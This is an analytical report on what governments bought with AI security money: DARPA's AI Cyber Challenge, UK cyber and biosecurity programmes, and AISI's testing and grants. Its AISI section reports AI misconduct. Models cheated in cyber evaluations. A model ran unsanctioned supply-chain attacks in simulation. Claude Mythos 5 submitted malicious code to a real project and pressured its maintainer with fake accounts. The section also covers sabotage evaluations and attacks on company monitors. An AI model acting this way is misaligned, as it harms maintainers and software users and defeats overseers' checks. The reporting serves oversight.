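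The contest's scoring weights reflect how much of a developer's time each submission saves or wastes. DARPA (2025) stressed in its scoring guide that a patch counted three times as much as the discovery of a vulnerability. Unlike curl's old bounty programme, the contest also penalised inaccurate submissions.

The penalty was mild, since a team that was wrong half the time lost only 6 per cent of its points, but it still decided second place. Without penalties, Theori, a company with researchers in the US and South Korea, would have had 227 points and the New York security firm Trail of Bits would have had 220. Theori lost 16 points to penalties and Trail of Bits lost less than one, so Theori came third and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Theori still placed that high even though the organisers counted fewer than a third of its patches as accurate. A maintainer who had to read more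 than three patches for every good one might have ranked it lower.

DARPA also changed the rules as it learned. In the semifinal, a team got credit for a patch only if it had first proved that the flaw existed, which disadvantaged systems that were better at fixing flaws than at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested every patch against the proofs from all seven teams. They also held three unscored practice rounds so that teams could discover problems before the problems cost them money.

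### The results, and three numbers that need care

The finalists together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, so Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave success rates of 77 per cent for finding and 61 per cent for patching. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now includes a correction: the administrator checked the records and found only 63, which raises the rates to 86 and 68 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, and their flaw-by-flaw results are consistent with 43 patched. DARPA's page still describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all 63 planted flaws. The share of identified flaws patched, 43 out of 54, is 80 per cent.

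In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37 and 25 per cent. The comparison is weak evidence of how much the prize improved the systems, because the final used different programs, flaws and rules, and the language models had improved in the meantime.

Sources also differ on the number of real flaws found. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues list 25, of which 12 had patches. Woeste, of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that handled the reports to maintainers, gives 27. Engineers at the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 before anyone contacted the affected projects. Some turned out not to matter for security. For example, the documentation of Apache POI, a library for reading office files, warns users to expect any type of error when it processes a document, so a file that triggers an error is not a security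 flaw by the project's standards. Developers had fixed several other bugs by the time the engineers examined them, and an existing testing service had already found one.

The figure DARPA publicised most was a cost of about $152 per task. Carney says this was the cost of each success, meaning a proof, patch, judgement or bundle. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, so $152 implies about 2,360 successes. But the submission counts published by Zhang and colleagues include only about 430 accurate submissions that weren't duplicates. One team sent in more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Duplicates probably explain the difference, in which case each useful result cost about $830. Each distinct planted flaw patched cost about $8,300, partly because seven teams were working on the same flaws.

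Even $830 may be cheap for a security report that comes with evidence, but it covers only running systems that already existed. The planted flaws had no value outside the contest. For its $29.5 million, DARPA got the systems, the people who had learned to build them and a large set of public test results.

### What it took to win

| Team | Final score | Patches counted as accurate | Spending in the final |
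|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 84% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 32% | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 23% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 75% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 33% | $7,800 |

Zhang and colleagues examined the code of all seven systems, the competition database and the logs to find out why some teams scored higher than others. They had good access and some stake in the answer, since the co-authors include Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta and staff of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the contest. Their main finding is that most of the gap in scores came from whether a system kept running.

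Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but then stopped scoring. The most likely cause is Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Preparing it for testing produced about a terabyte of files, which could fill a system's disks. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug found many flaws but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted patches. Even the winner failed on every challenge that used Apache POI, and its logs showed no sign of a problem.

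Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the flaws were to find and patch by trying simple methods on them under laboratory conditions. They began with fuzzing, which feeds a program generated inputs until one makes it crash. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They then gave two simple AI agents the proof of each flaw and asked for patches. A minimal agent that searches the code and proposes a fix patched 31 of the 63, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, patched 33. A team that had only applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

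The laboratory test was easier than the contest because each method worked on one flaw at a time, the agents didn't have to find the flaws first, and no other tasks shared the machines. The finalists also found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Language models helped most when a system had to check a recent change to the code, or when only a very specific input would trigger the flaw. In one case, the input had to follow the format of an internet protocol, and random changes almost never produce such an input.

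Patches were harder to judge than discoveries. Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, meaning that the program compiled, the crash was gone and the existing tests still worked. Two experts read them and found that 20 were wrong, as were 26 of the simpler agent's 57. Some patches hid the symptom, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds instead of repairing its cause. Another stopped a crash in an image library but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Running Claude Code for the whole experiment cost about $120, and checking its patches took a person a week.

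The best finalists did better than this. Zhang and colleagues put the share of bad patches at 16 per cent for Team Atlanta and 21 per cent for Trail of Bits. The share that was actually faulty may be lower, because the scoring rules also counted redundant patches as inaccurate. The more accurate teams tested each patch against several proofs, attacked the patched program again, or had a model criticise the result. The organisers still had to check patches by hand after the contest. If payment had depended on automatic tests alone, DARPA would have paid for many bad repairs.

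The prize mostly rewarded engineering that worked unattended on a wide range of fairly ordinary flaws. For a government that wants safer hospital software, this is arguably a better purchase than a brilliant method that works on one program. But the contest rewarded reliability on DARPA's own servers, with a budget of up to $135,000 per team, and gave no points for whether anyone else could install the system.

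### After the prizes

The finalists released their code, but at first it was of little use to most outsiders. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven systems more than half a year after the final and described them as "largely unusable outside their original teams". All seven targeted the competition's cloud environment, which no longer existed. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had also built its own version of the same infrastructure, such as tools to cap spending on AI models, and nobody could combine the best fuzzer from one system with the best patcher from another.

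"Largely unusable" may be a little harsh, because three teams had published standalone versions and a fourth had published a guide to running its system locally. Chin and colleagues were also presenting their own remedy, OSS-CRS, a free framework that runs such systems on ordinary machines, works with more than 1,000 open-source projects and lets the user set a spending limit. They moved the winning system onto it, tried it on eight projects and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. DARPA could have asked for something like this in the rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests include a track with tight resource limits and plan deployment with open-source communities.

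DARPA paid for real-world use after the final through the $1.4 million bonus. The finalists proposed important programs to examine, and the agency reviewed the proposals and tracked how the teams worked with maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and that DARPA had paid out $830,000.

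That is an average of exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. If all teams had shared one $10,000 limit per project, DARPA would have needed at least 83 projects to spend $830,000, so the limit probably applied to each team separately, and several teams probably collected money for the same project. Curl's bounty paid a little over $1,100 per confirmed vulnerability, though DARPA's money also bought patches and help for the maintainers. The government kept the remaining $570,000, and keeping unspent money is one of the attractions of paying for results.

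The teams have kept finding vulnerabilities since then. Woeste reports that the Fuzzing Brain team has found 62 in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them, or 69 per cent, and fixed 36. By comparison, about 15 per cent of curl's ordinary reports are confirmed. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 more in 16 projects, and 42-b3yond-6ug found 22 in the Linux kernel and other software. Some of these may also be among the 83, so the figures can't simply be added up.

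OpenSSF's Cyber Reasoning Systems Special Interest Group hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, has accepted a third tool, and plans to work out good practice for projects that want to use them. OpenSSF had also brought in OSTIF to handle the real flaws from the final, and it now helps to check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. In October OpenSSF (2026) published a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. This work suits a forum because it is largely coordination, and public money had already paid for the expensive part, building the systems.

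Critical infrastructure operators have been much slower to respond. DARPA briefed the councils that represent sectors such as health care and introduced teams to operators. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organisations. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work in their environment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. The best result so far is a project between Trail of Bits and the Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for it, because device software usually comes as machine code and the contest had used readable source code.

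When the teams fix an open-source component, operators whose equipment contains it can benefit without using the tools themselves, but only if the supplier passes the fix on and the operator installs it. Many infrastructure operators struggle to test or install patches.

### Would the tools have appeared anyway?

In spring 2026, about eight months after the final, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company considered it too dangerous for public release. In June, OpenAI started Patch the Planet, a programme to help open-source projects deal with bugs (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). By September, several industry coalitions had begun similar efforts (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). These developments raise the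 question of whether DARPA paid for something that would have happened anyway.

The best evidence that it did is the speed at which general models improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, on which models went from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. Anthropic's own scans produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months. Since October it has offered open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. The finalists' systems also depended on AI companies all along. About 94 per cent of their spending on language models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone may copy the software surrounding the models, which is open source, but users still have to pay for a model to run inside it.

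If the companies would have supplied equivalent tools by spring 2026 without the contest, DARPA bought a head start of about eight months, at roughly $3.7 million in prize money per month. Everyone except the finalists lost most of that head start because of the difficulties that Chin and colleagues describe. Chin and colleagues published their framework in March 2026, shortly before the companies' tools arrived.

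The finalists disagree. Nighswander said of Mythos that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on Claude without realising it and get poor bug reports, while the contest's tools are much cheaper and about as effective. Both men work for firms that compete with the AI companies for attention, and Theori sells its system commercially. No published test compares the finalists' current systems with Mythos or OpenAI's tools at the same cost. Price matters less to open-source projects now that Anthropic scans them for free, but it still matters to a hospital supplier with private code, which can run an open system on its own machines and control its spending.

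A better argument for the prize is that DARPA decided back in 2023 to value a good patch above a good report. The AI companies' services now find more potential bugs than people can keep up with. Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidates, and the company calls human checking the bottleneck. In November, Wolf and Cochran (2026) described a pilot in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

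Good patches remain scarce. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked two leading models from mid-2026 to repair six serious real vulnerabilities. The models rarely closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Six difficult cases can't show how models do on ordinary flaws, but Zhang and colleagues found similar failures with an older model, in which patches passed the tests but left the cause in place. The finalists' methods for catching such mistakes are public, and companies that sell scanning have less reason to publish theirs.

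It is hard to say how much of this depended on the contest. Trail of Bits and the university teams had been working on automated security before 2023, and some of them would have built something with language models anyway. But without the contest they would have had no duty to release it, and probably less reason to work on patches for two years. The prize therefore seems to have added little to finding flaws and more to open methods of repairing them. A second prize for finding flaws would add little now. The $570,000 that DARPA never paid out would achieve more if it paid for patches that maintainers accept, including the time maintainers take to read them.

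## What are national cyber and biological defence programmes buying?

DARPA paid teams to build repair tools but mostly left it to others to use them, whereas Britain now plans to run some of its AI defences itself. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October ahead of the Budget, lists security items totalling £415 million. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, gets £120 million. The other £295 million is for defence against cyberattacks and biological threats, including those AI plays no part in. AI companies have little reason to pay for that defence themselves.

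### What the October package pays for

| | Money | What the government is buying | Who gets the money, and how | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents that find weaknesses and respond to attacks | £25m goes to UK companies through a challenge fund, with no breakdown of the other £35m | When the agents will start work, and what they may do without human approval |
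| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | AI scanning of critical infrastructure and the wider economy | A new centre, with no named suppliers | When scanning will start, and who must repair what it finds |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | AI tools to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments | A new independent non-profit | Director, site, start date and how long the money must last |
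| Other biosecurity work | £65m | Better surveillance, and medicines and vaccines for priority pathogens | No named recipients | How the money divides between the two, and how the government will award it |

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, wants the Cyber Shield to do what human security teams do today, but faster. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend against attacks. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the agents would also scan critical internet addresses, warn each other about intruders and block malicious websites across the country. The NCSC plans to try the agents first with government and infrastructure operators, then move to systems that can spread commercially. GCHQ's director wants the Shield operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ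 outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

The NCSC still has to develop much of this, which is presumably why the package includes a challenge fund. Challenge funds usually invite companies to propose solutions to a stated problem. The Treasury did not say whether winners would receive grants, contracts or prizes, so it isn't clear who loses money if an idea fails. Singapore launched a smaller fund in November, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore launches $5.6 million funding to develop solutions to cybersecurity challenges* (2026), and it is too new to have results.

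The NERV Centre is closer to a public service, because it will use AI tools to look for security holes in systems that mostly belong to others. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Treasury did not say when it would deploy the tools for either cyber programme, or how far they would act without human oversight. Oversight matters more if the tools can take actions such as disconnecting a hospital's server than if they only write reports.

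The Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit rather than a government department or a contractor. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as having enough autonomy to move as fast as a commercial laboratory. The government has set the mission and the first two tasks, detecting new threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, and will leave most other decisions to the lab. This makes sense when nobody can specify the best way to detect an unknown virus. But the government will find it harder to tell whether the lab is doing well, because it has set no target such as detecting an outbreak a certain number of days sooner.

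Even the size of the lab's budget is unclear. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the government did not say over what period it would spend the £100 million. Spending it over four years would give the lab £25 million a year, while spending it over ten would give £10 million. The Cabinet Office also hopes to attract philanthropic money.

### What the cyber pilots found

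The main evidence that Britain can use AI in this way comes from two government pilots. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says they helped identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The case study it links to covers only the first pilot, which produced 407 findings.

According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, staff from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to scan the government's public code. The centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the technology department, gave the teams access to AI models and let them build their own tools. It started with public code because departments had checked it before publication, so they could send it to AI companies with little further review.

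The centre did not list the models used. It mentioned Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as examples of recent progress. One department wrote reusable instructions for Claude, so at least that department used Anthropic's models. The centre found that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it. The best results came from giving models narrow tasks within a larger process.

One team passed each program through six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous stage's findings. In one case the system downgraded a finding after detecting a backup mechanism. A team member then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. Another team first ran ordinary scanning software, then had models examine whether separate weaknesses could be combined into an attack.

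One of the serious findings was a flaw in an automated process attached to the code of an important digital service. Anybody could post a specially written comment on a proposed change to the code, and the process would run part of it as a program. An attacker could have used this to steal access credentials and alter the code.

The centre did not say how many of the 407 weaknesses were critical. Some were already known, and other safeguards were limiting the harm they could do. The centre reported that departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and patched the high-risk ones they judged exploitable, and it found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. It did not claim that departments had fixed everything on the list, so the Cabinet Office's "identify and fix" goes further than the case study. Stan also reports that in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the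 BBC that AI had uncovered 500 new flaws in some public bodies. If that figure covers the same two pilots, up to half of the 1,000 were new.

The first pilot used £13,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, or £32 per finding. DARPA paid an average of $10,000 for each vulnerability in the real-world phase of its contest. These figures are not really comparable, because DARPA's money also bought patches, while the British figure counts every finding on the list and excludes salaries.

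If each of the nine organisations sent three people for one day a week, at £400 per person per day, their time would cost £43,200 over four weeks, more than three times as much as the tokens. Staff time and tokens together would cost about £138 per finding. If only one finding in five was worth fixing, each useful one would cost about £690. That would still be a good price for finding a flaw that could let a stranger take over a government service.

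AI companies' own tools have made finding flaws even cheaper, so the cost of scanning can't justify the NERV Centre. A budget of £70 million would cover the tokens for about 2.2 million findings at £32 each, far more than anyone could check. Most of the centre's money therefore needs to go to other work, such as getting permission to scan, checking the results and making sure that somebody acts on them.

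### Running a defence instead of funding a tool

A government's funding for a tool can end once the tool works, but the operator has to keep paying for computing, staff and updates for as long as people rely on it. Even a free AI agent could be expensive for a hospital if two members of staff have to supervise it. If the £35 million outside the Cyber Shield's challenge fund had to last for GCHQ's five years, it would provide £7 million a year. The sectors that GCHQ wants to protect include energy, water, health care, transport and finance. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that public bodies and infrastructure operators may struggle to sustain the investment that AI on this scale requires.

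Whoever runs a defence also needs access to other people's systems. The first pilot mostly avoided this problem by using public code, although the centre planned to include private code in a second phase. AISI had more direct experience of it when it spent two weeks attacking a copy of its own research platform. The copy held no real data and was completely separate from the system that researchers used. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how an AI agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

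One model combined five steps to find a way in, using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route. A basic alarm system detected nothing, but a more advanced one flagged some of the agent's behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. This would be awkward on a live network, where a hospital that lets a friendly agent probe its defences must be able to tell it apart from a real attacker. An attacker who took over the friendly agent would also gain its access.

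An infrastructure operator has good reasons to be careful about granting such access. If an agent shut down the wrong machine, the operator's staff would have to deal with the consequences, and its regulator might ask why it had let the agent in. The NCSC therefore wants agents that can work under the control of individual organisations and still take part in national operations. The Treasury is paying for early work on a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies could try such tools. In *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026), Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ said the biggest challenge would be getting government, infrastructure operators and private industry to share intelligence in a way they trust and can act on.

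Some parts of the Shield still need a public operator. Blocking a website nationwide can stop an attack in minutes, but a mistake could cut thousands of people off from their bank. No contract could list every case in which blocking is justified, so somebody needs what Hart and colleagues call residual control, the right to decide cases the contract doesn't cover. Voters can hold a minister responsible for those decisions more easily than they can a supplier. The government could still buy the software from companies.

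A government programme that finds a flaw also has a duty to act on it, whereas a research team can publish its method and move on. If the NERV Centre finds weaknesses in a water company's control system and nobody repairs them, the government holds a list that attackers would want to steal. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked in Computer Weekly whether operators would act on the findings or the findings would "simply disappear into the abyss".

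Suppose the centre confirms 1,000 flaws a month and their owners can repair 600. After a year, 4,800 known flaws remain open. If the centre doubles its findings to 2,000 a month, the backlog grows to 16,800 and the owners are no safer, unless the longer list helps them choose more urgent repairs. The money would do more good if it paid engineers to help the owners make repairs. Galbraith (2026) likewise argues in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of both cyber programmes depends on execution as well as technology.

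The teams that fix software vulnerabilities are already busy. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that big technology suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers had patched more than 1,000 in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

AISI's exercise shows how much staff time it can take to sort the findings. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer then found that many described smaller problems than the model had suggested or flaws that nobody could exploit, and that some described deliberate design choices. This method took the most staff time and needed AISI's most experienced engineers, while the whole project used less than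 £1,000 of tokens.

Michael Jepson of the security company CybaVerse told Computer Weekly that organisations breached today mostly fail at the basics, such as strong passwords and correct settings, and that many of these failures aren't technical flaws an AI agent would flag. He may be right about passwords, but AISI's agents found several incorrect settings, including one that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. His objection is a better reason to begin with basic checks than to give up on AI scanning. Those checks would also be easier to audit than an agent that changes a live network.

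### Safety or industrial policy?

Part of the October money is meant to help British companies grow, which makes it harder to tell how much safety the government is buying. The Sovereign AI research procurement scheme is an example. In August, HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) opened four competitions. Companies could propose ways to raise productivity in the health service, make AI computing more efficient, connect AI to defence systems, or test the security and resilience of AI agents.

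Only the last competition, which the government runs with the NCSC, is mainly about buying safety, and none of the money from the first two contracts appears to have gone to it. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), published on 2 December, the defence company Arondite won £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers. Doubleword won £2 million to give the government access to openly available models on British infrastructure for 18 months, and hopes to halve the cost of running them. By then the Cabinet Office described the scheme as worth £180 million, so the two contracts make up less than 3 per cent of it.

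One way to distinguish spending on safety from support for domestic industry is to ask whether the government would buy the same thing from a foreign company. Suppose a British company offers a test for AI agents at £3 million and a foreign company offers an equally good one at £2 million. If the government chooses the British company, the extra £1 million supports British industry. That money may be well spent, but it doesn't make agents safer. The same question applies to the Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund, which is for UK companies.

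Winners of the procurement scheme keep their intellectual property so they can sell the result in Britain and abroad. This may be a sensible way to help a start-up, and a company that expects later sales may accept a lower price from the government. But if a winner develops a better way to test AI agents and charges for it, small developers may not be able to afford it. DARPA made its finalists publish their systems. Britain could require this too in the agent-testing competition, or offer winners more money if they release their tests.

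Still, some support for British suppliers also contributes to security. Arondite's contract should let the armed forces replace an AI model without rebuilding the systems around it, although it doesn't make any model safer. Being able to switch would be valuable if a foreign supplier stopped serving them. In June the US government barred non-American users from Anthropic's most powerful models, according to *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026). It was unclear at the time how the ban would affect Britain's cyber pilots.

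### Whose models will the Biosecurity Lab use?

The new Biosecurity Lab will depend heavily on American companies. OpenAI has promised it £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits and other support. Both will also give the lab "trusted access" to their models, and Anthropic will provide technical help. The government advertises up to £300 million for the lab, but two-thirds of that is not cash, and the lab can't use model credits to hire biologists, collect wastewater samples or run vaccine trials.

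The credits may also be worth less to the lab than their list price. Suppose the lab would have bought £20 million of model use with its own money. The first £20 million of the £200 million in credits frees that money for other work, so it is worth as much as cash. The other £180 million pays for use that the lab would not have bought at full price, so it is worth less than £180 million to the lab. The credits may also cost the companies much less than their list price to provide. If serving £1 of model use costs them 40p, the full gift costs them £80 million.

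The bigger worry is that the lab will come to depend on the companies donating credits. Researchers will build their methods around the models they can use for free, and may find it hard to switch when the credits run out. The lab also plans to work on biological risks that AI makes worse, so it could discover that a donor's model helps people make a dangerous virus. The Cabinet Office did not say, when it announced the lab, whether the companies could withdraw their credits or see such results before publication. Even if the companies behave well, their own government could cut off access, as it did in June. The NCSC calls the Cyber Shield a "sovereign" capability, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, but also says it can't build the Shield without help from frontier AI companies.

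Defenders of the deal can reply that no public laboratory could otherwise use such models. A lab with £100 million can't train a comparable model, and refusing the offer would leave it with weaker tools than many private researchers have. Trusted access may matter more than the credits. AI companies have reason to restrict models that are good at biology, because the same knowledge can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, so money alone may not be enough to get access.

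This is a strong argument for accepting access, but a weaker one for relying on free credits. The first cyber pilot worked with £13,000 of tokens, so a public body can afford modest model use. If the lab paid for its essential use, it could negotiate notice periods and the right to publish, and keep the donated credits for larger experiments. It would still need the companies' permission to use restricted models, and a British contract could not override an American export ban.

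The lab will at least have more than one supplier. Google DeepMind plans to join the lab's research and may provide access to its own models, and the British company Basecamp Research will share its AI models for biology. Doubleword's contract could provide another fallback for ordinary tasks. In the cyber pilot, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that many leading and near-leading models scanned code about equally well if people set up the work well. If the same is true in biology, the lab could lose a supplier and carry on. But biology may be different, especially if the most useful models are the restricted ones.

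## What have AI security institutes delivered with grants and their own staff?

AISI, the British institute that gets an extra £120 million from the October package, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It employs more than 100 technical staff, who test advanced AI models, often before their public release. It also gives grants to outside researchers, most of them at universities and non-profits.

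### What the staff can do that outsiders can't

A government needs the company's permission as well as money to test a model before its release. AISI has had such permission since 2024. Late that year, AISI and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025, AISI's staff examined an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment. They have also attacked the monitors that AI companies run internally to catch misbehaving models. A university group could invent such attacks but would rarely get to try them on a company's private systems.

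It is particularly hard to find out whether a model would secretly sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during tests, so the team also asked models to tell evaluations from records of AISI's own work with Claude Code. The models did little better than guessing. Souly and colleagues warn that their method could still miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that it won't be caught.

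Some of this testing has led companies to change their products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had responded to some by retraining filters and making engineering fixes. Anthropic said that it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a way around them that worked on almost any harmful request. Both companies described changes to the protections around a model, which are easier to alter than the model's own tendencies. They also had a reason to present themselves as responsive.

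Anyone can use much of what the staff build. AISI released Inspect, its framework for writing and running tests of language models, as open source in April 2024. It has since published a library for experiments on controlling AI agents, a test of whether agents can break out of the closed environments meant to contain them, and a tool that saves computing costs by stopping an evaluation once the result is precise enough.

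A contractor could have written most of this software, but the staff who build it work alongside the staff who test models and can change it when a new model makes it inadequate. For example, AISI found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and a contract signed that January would probably not have covered work to address this.

AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and a company that disliked its findings could give it less time with the next model. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder". So far the need for access hasn't stopped AISI from publishing unwelcome results. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks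 (slipping malicious code into a component that other software relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

In-house testing also makes the government responsible for accidents. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), the model had internet access during the test while its cyber safeguards were switched off.

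AISI disclosed the incident itself, tightened the security of its tests and published an investigation into the model's behaviour. A contractor hoping to renew its contract might have been slower to disclose. Private testers have had similar trouble. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites Meta's account of a misconfigured test by an outside company and a news report in which Google said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. The incidents are therefore weak evidence against government testing in particular, but they show that such testing needs a budget for security as well as for researchers.

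### Three ways to apply for a grant

AISI has opened three main grant programmes for outside researchers.

| Programme | Opened | Size of grant | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | Up to £200,000 | Making society more resilient as AI spreads into finance, health care and energy |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Unresolved questions in AI security, such as cyberattacks and misuse |
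| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million, occasionally more | Preventing harm from AI systems that act against people's intentions |

The first programme funded 20 projects. AISI's *Grants* asks applicants to the second to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". A funder can rarely check such a claim of additionality. A university group that says it would drop a project without the money may look for another grant instead.

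The Alignment Project is much larger. AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Open Philanthropy was then the largest philanthropic funder of such work and also Transformer's main funder.

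Researchers had six weeks to send in a short proposal. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and gave each a "research sponsor" from its own staff, who spent three or four weeks helping to improve the plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60 to fund, which was fewer than 8 per cent of all applications and nearly 60 per cent of the shortlist.

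The two-stage application process spared researchers a lot of wasted work. Suppose a short proposal takes three working days to write and a full one takes another fifteen. If all 800 applicants had written both, they would have spent 14,400 days. With the shortlist, the total would be about 3,900 days. However, applicants rejected at the first stage got no individual feedback, so they learned little from applying.

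The winners have a good deal of freedom, but their grants come with conditions, which AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out. Researchers propose the project and keep the intellectual property, while the programme gets a free licence to use it. They typically have a monthly call with their sponsor and write a final report. If a project can't be completed and there is no valid reason, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back.

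The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after a progress report. This is still push funding, but grantees have to cover the first month's wages themselves. A group of five researchers who cost £8,000 a month each would need at least £40,000 upfront. A university can easily cover that, but a new non-profit might have to ask for the single advance payment that AISI allows in exceptional cases.

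Companies that apply may instead get money from private investors in exchange for a share of the business. This suits a start-up that plans to sell a monitoring tool, but not research whose results everyone can use for free.

### Was the £27 million awarded or only available?

In February 2026 new partners added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. Official sources have since described this figure both as funding available and as funding awarded. AISI's February announcement called it "total funding available". The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said that £27 million "will now be made available", and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* repeated this. But AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the programme's current website, says that over £27 million "were awarded to over 60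 projects" in the first round.

The figures fit the second description. An even split of £27 million among 60 projects is £450,000 each, well within the range of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI also said its contribution would pay for more projects in the round already under way. The fund was probably £27 million in February, and the first round probably committed all or nearly all of it.

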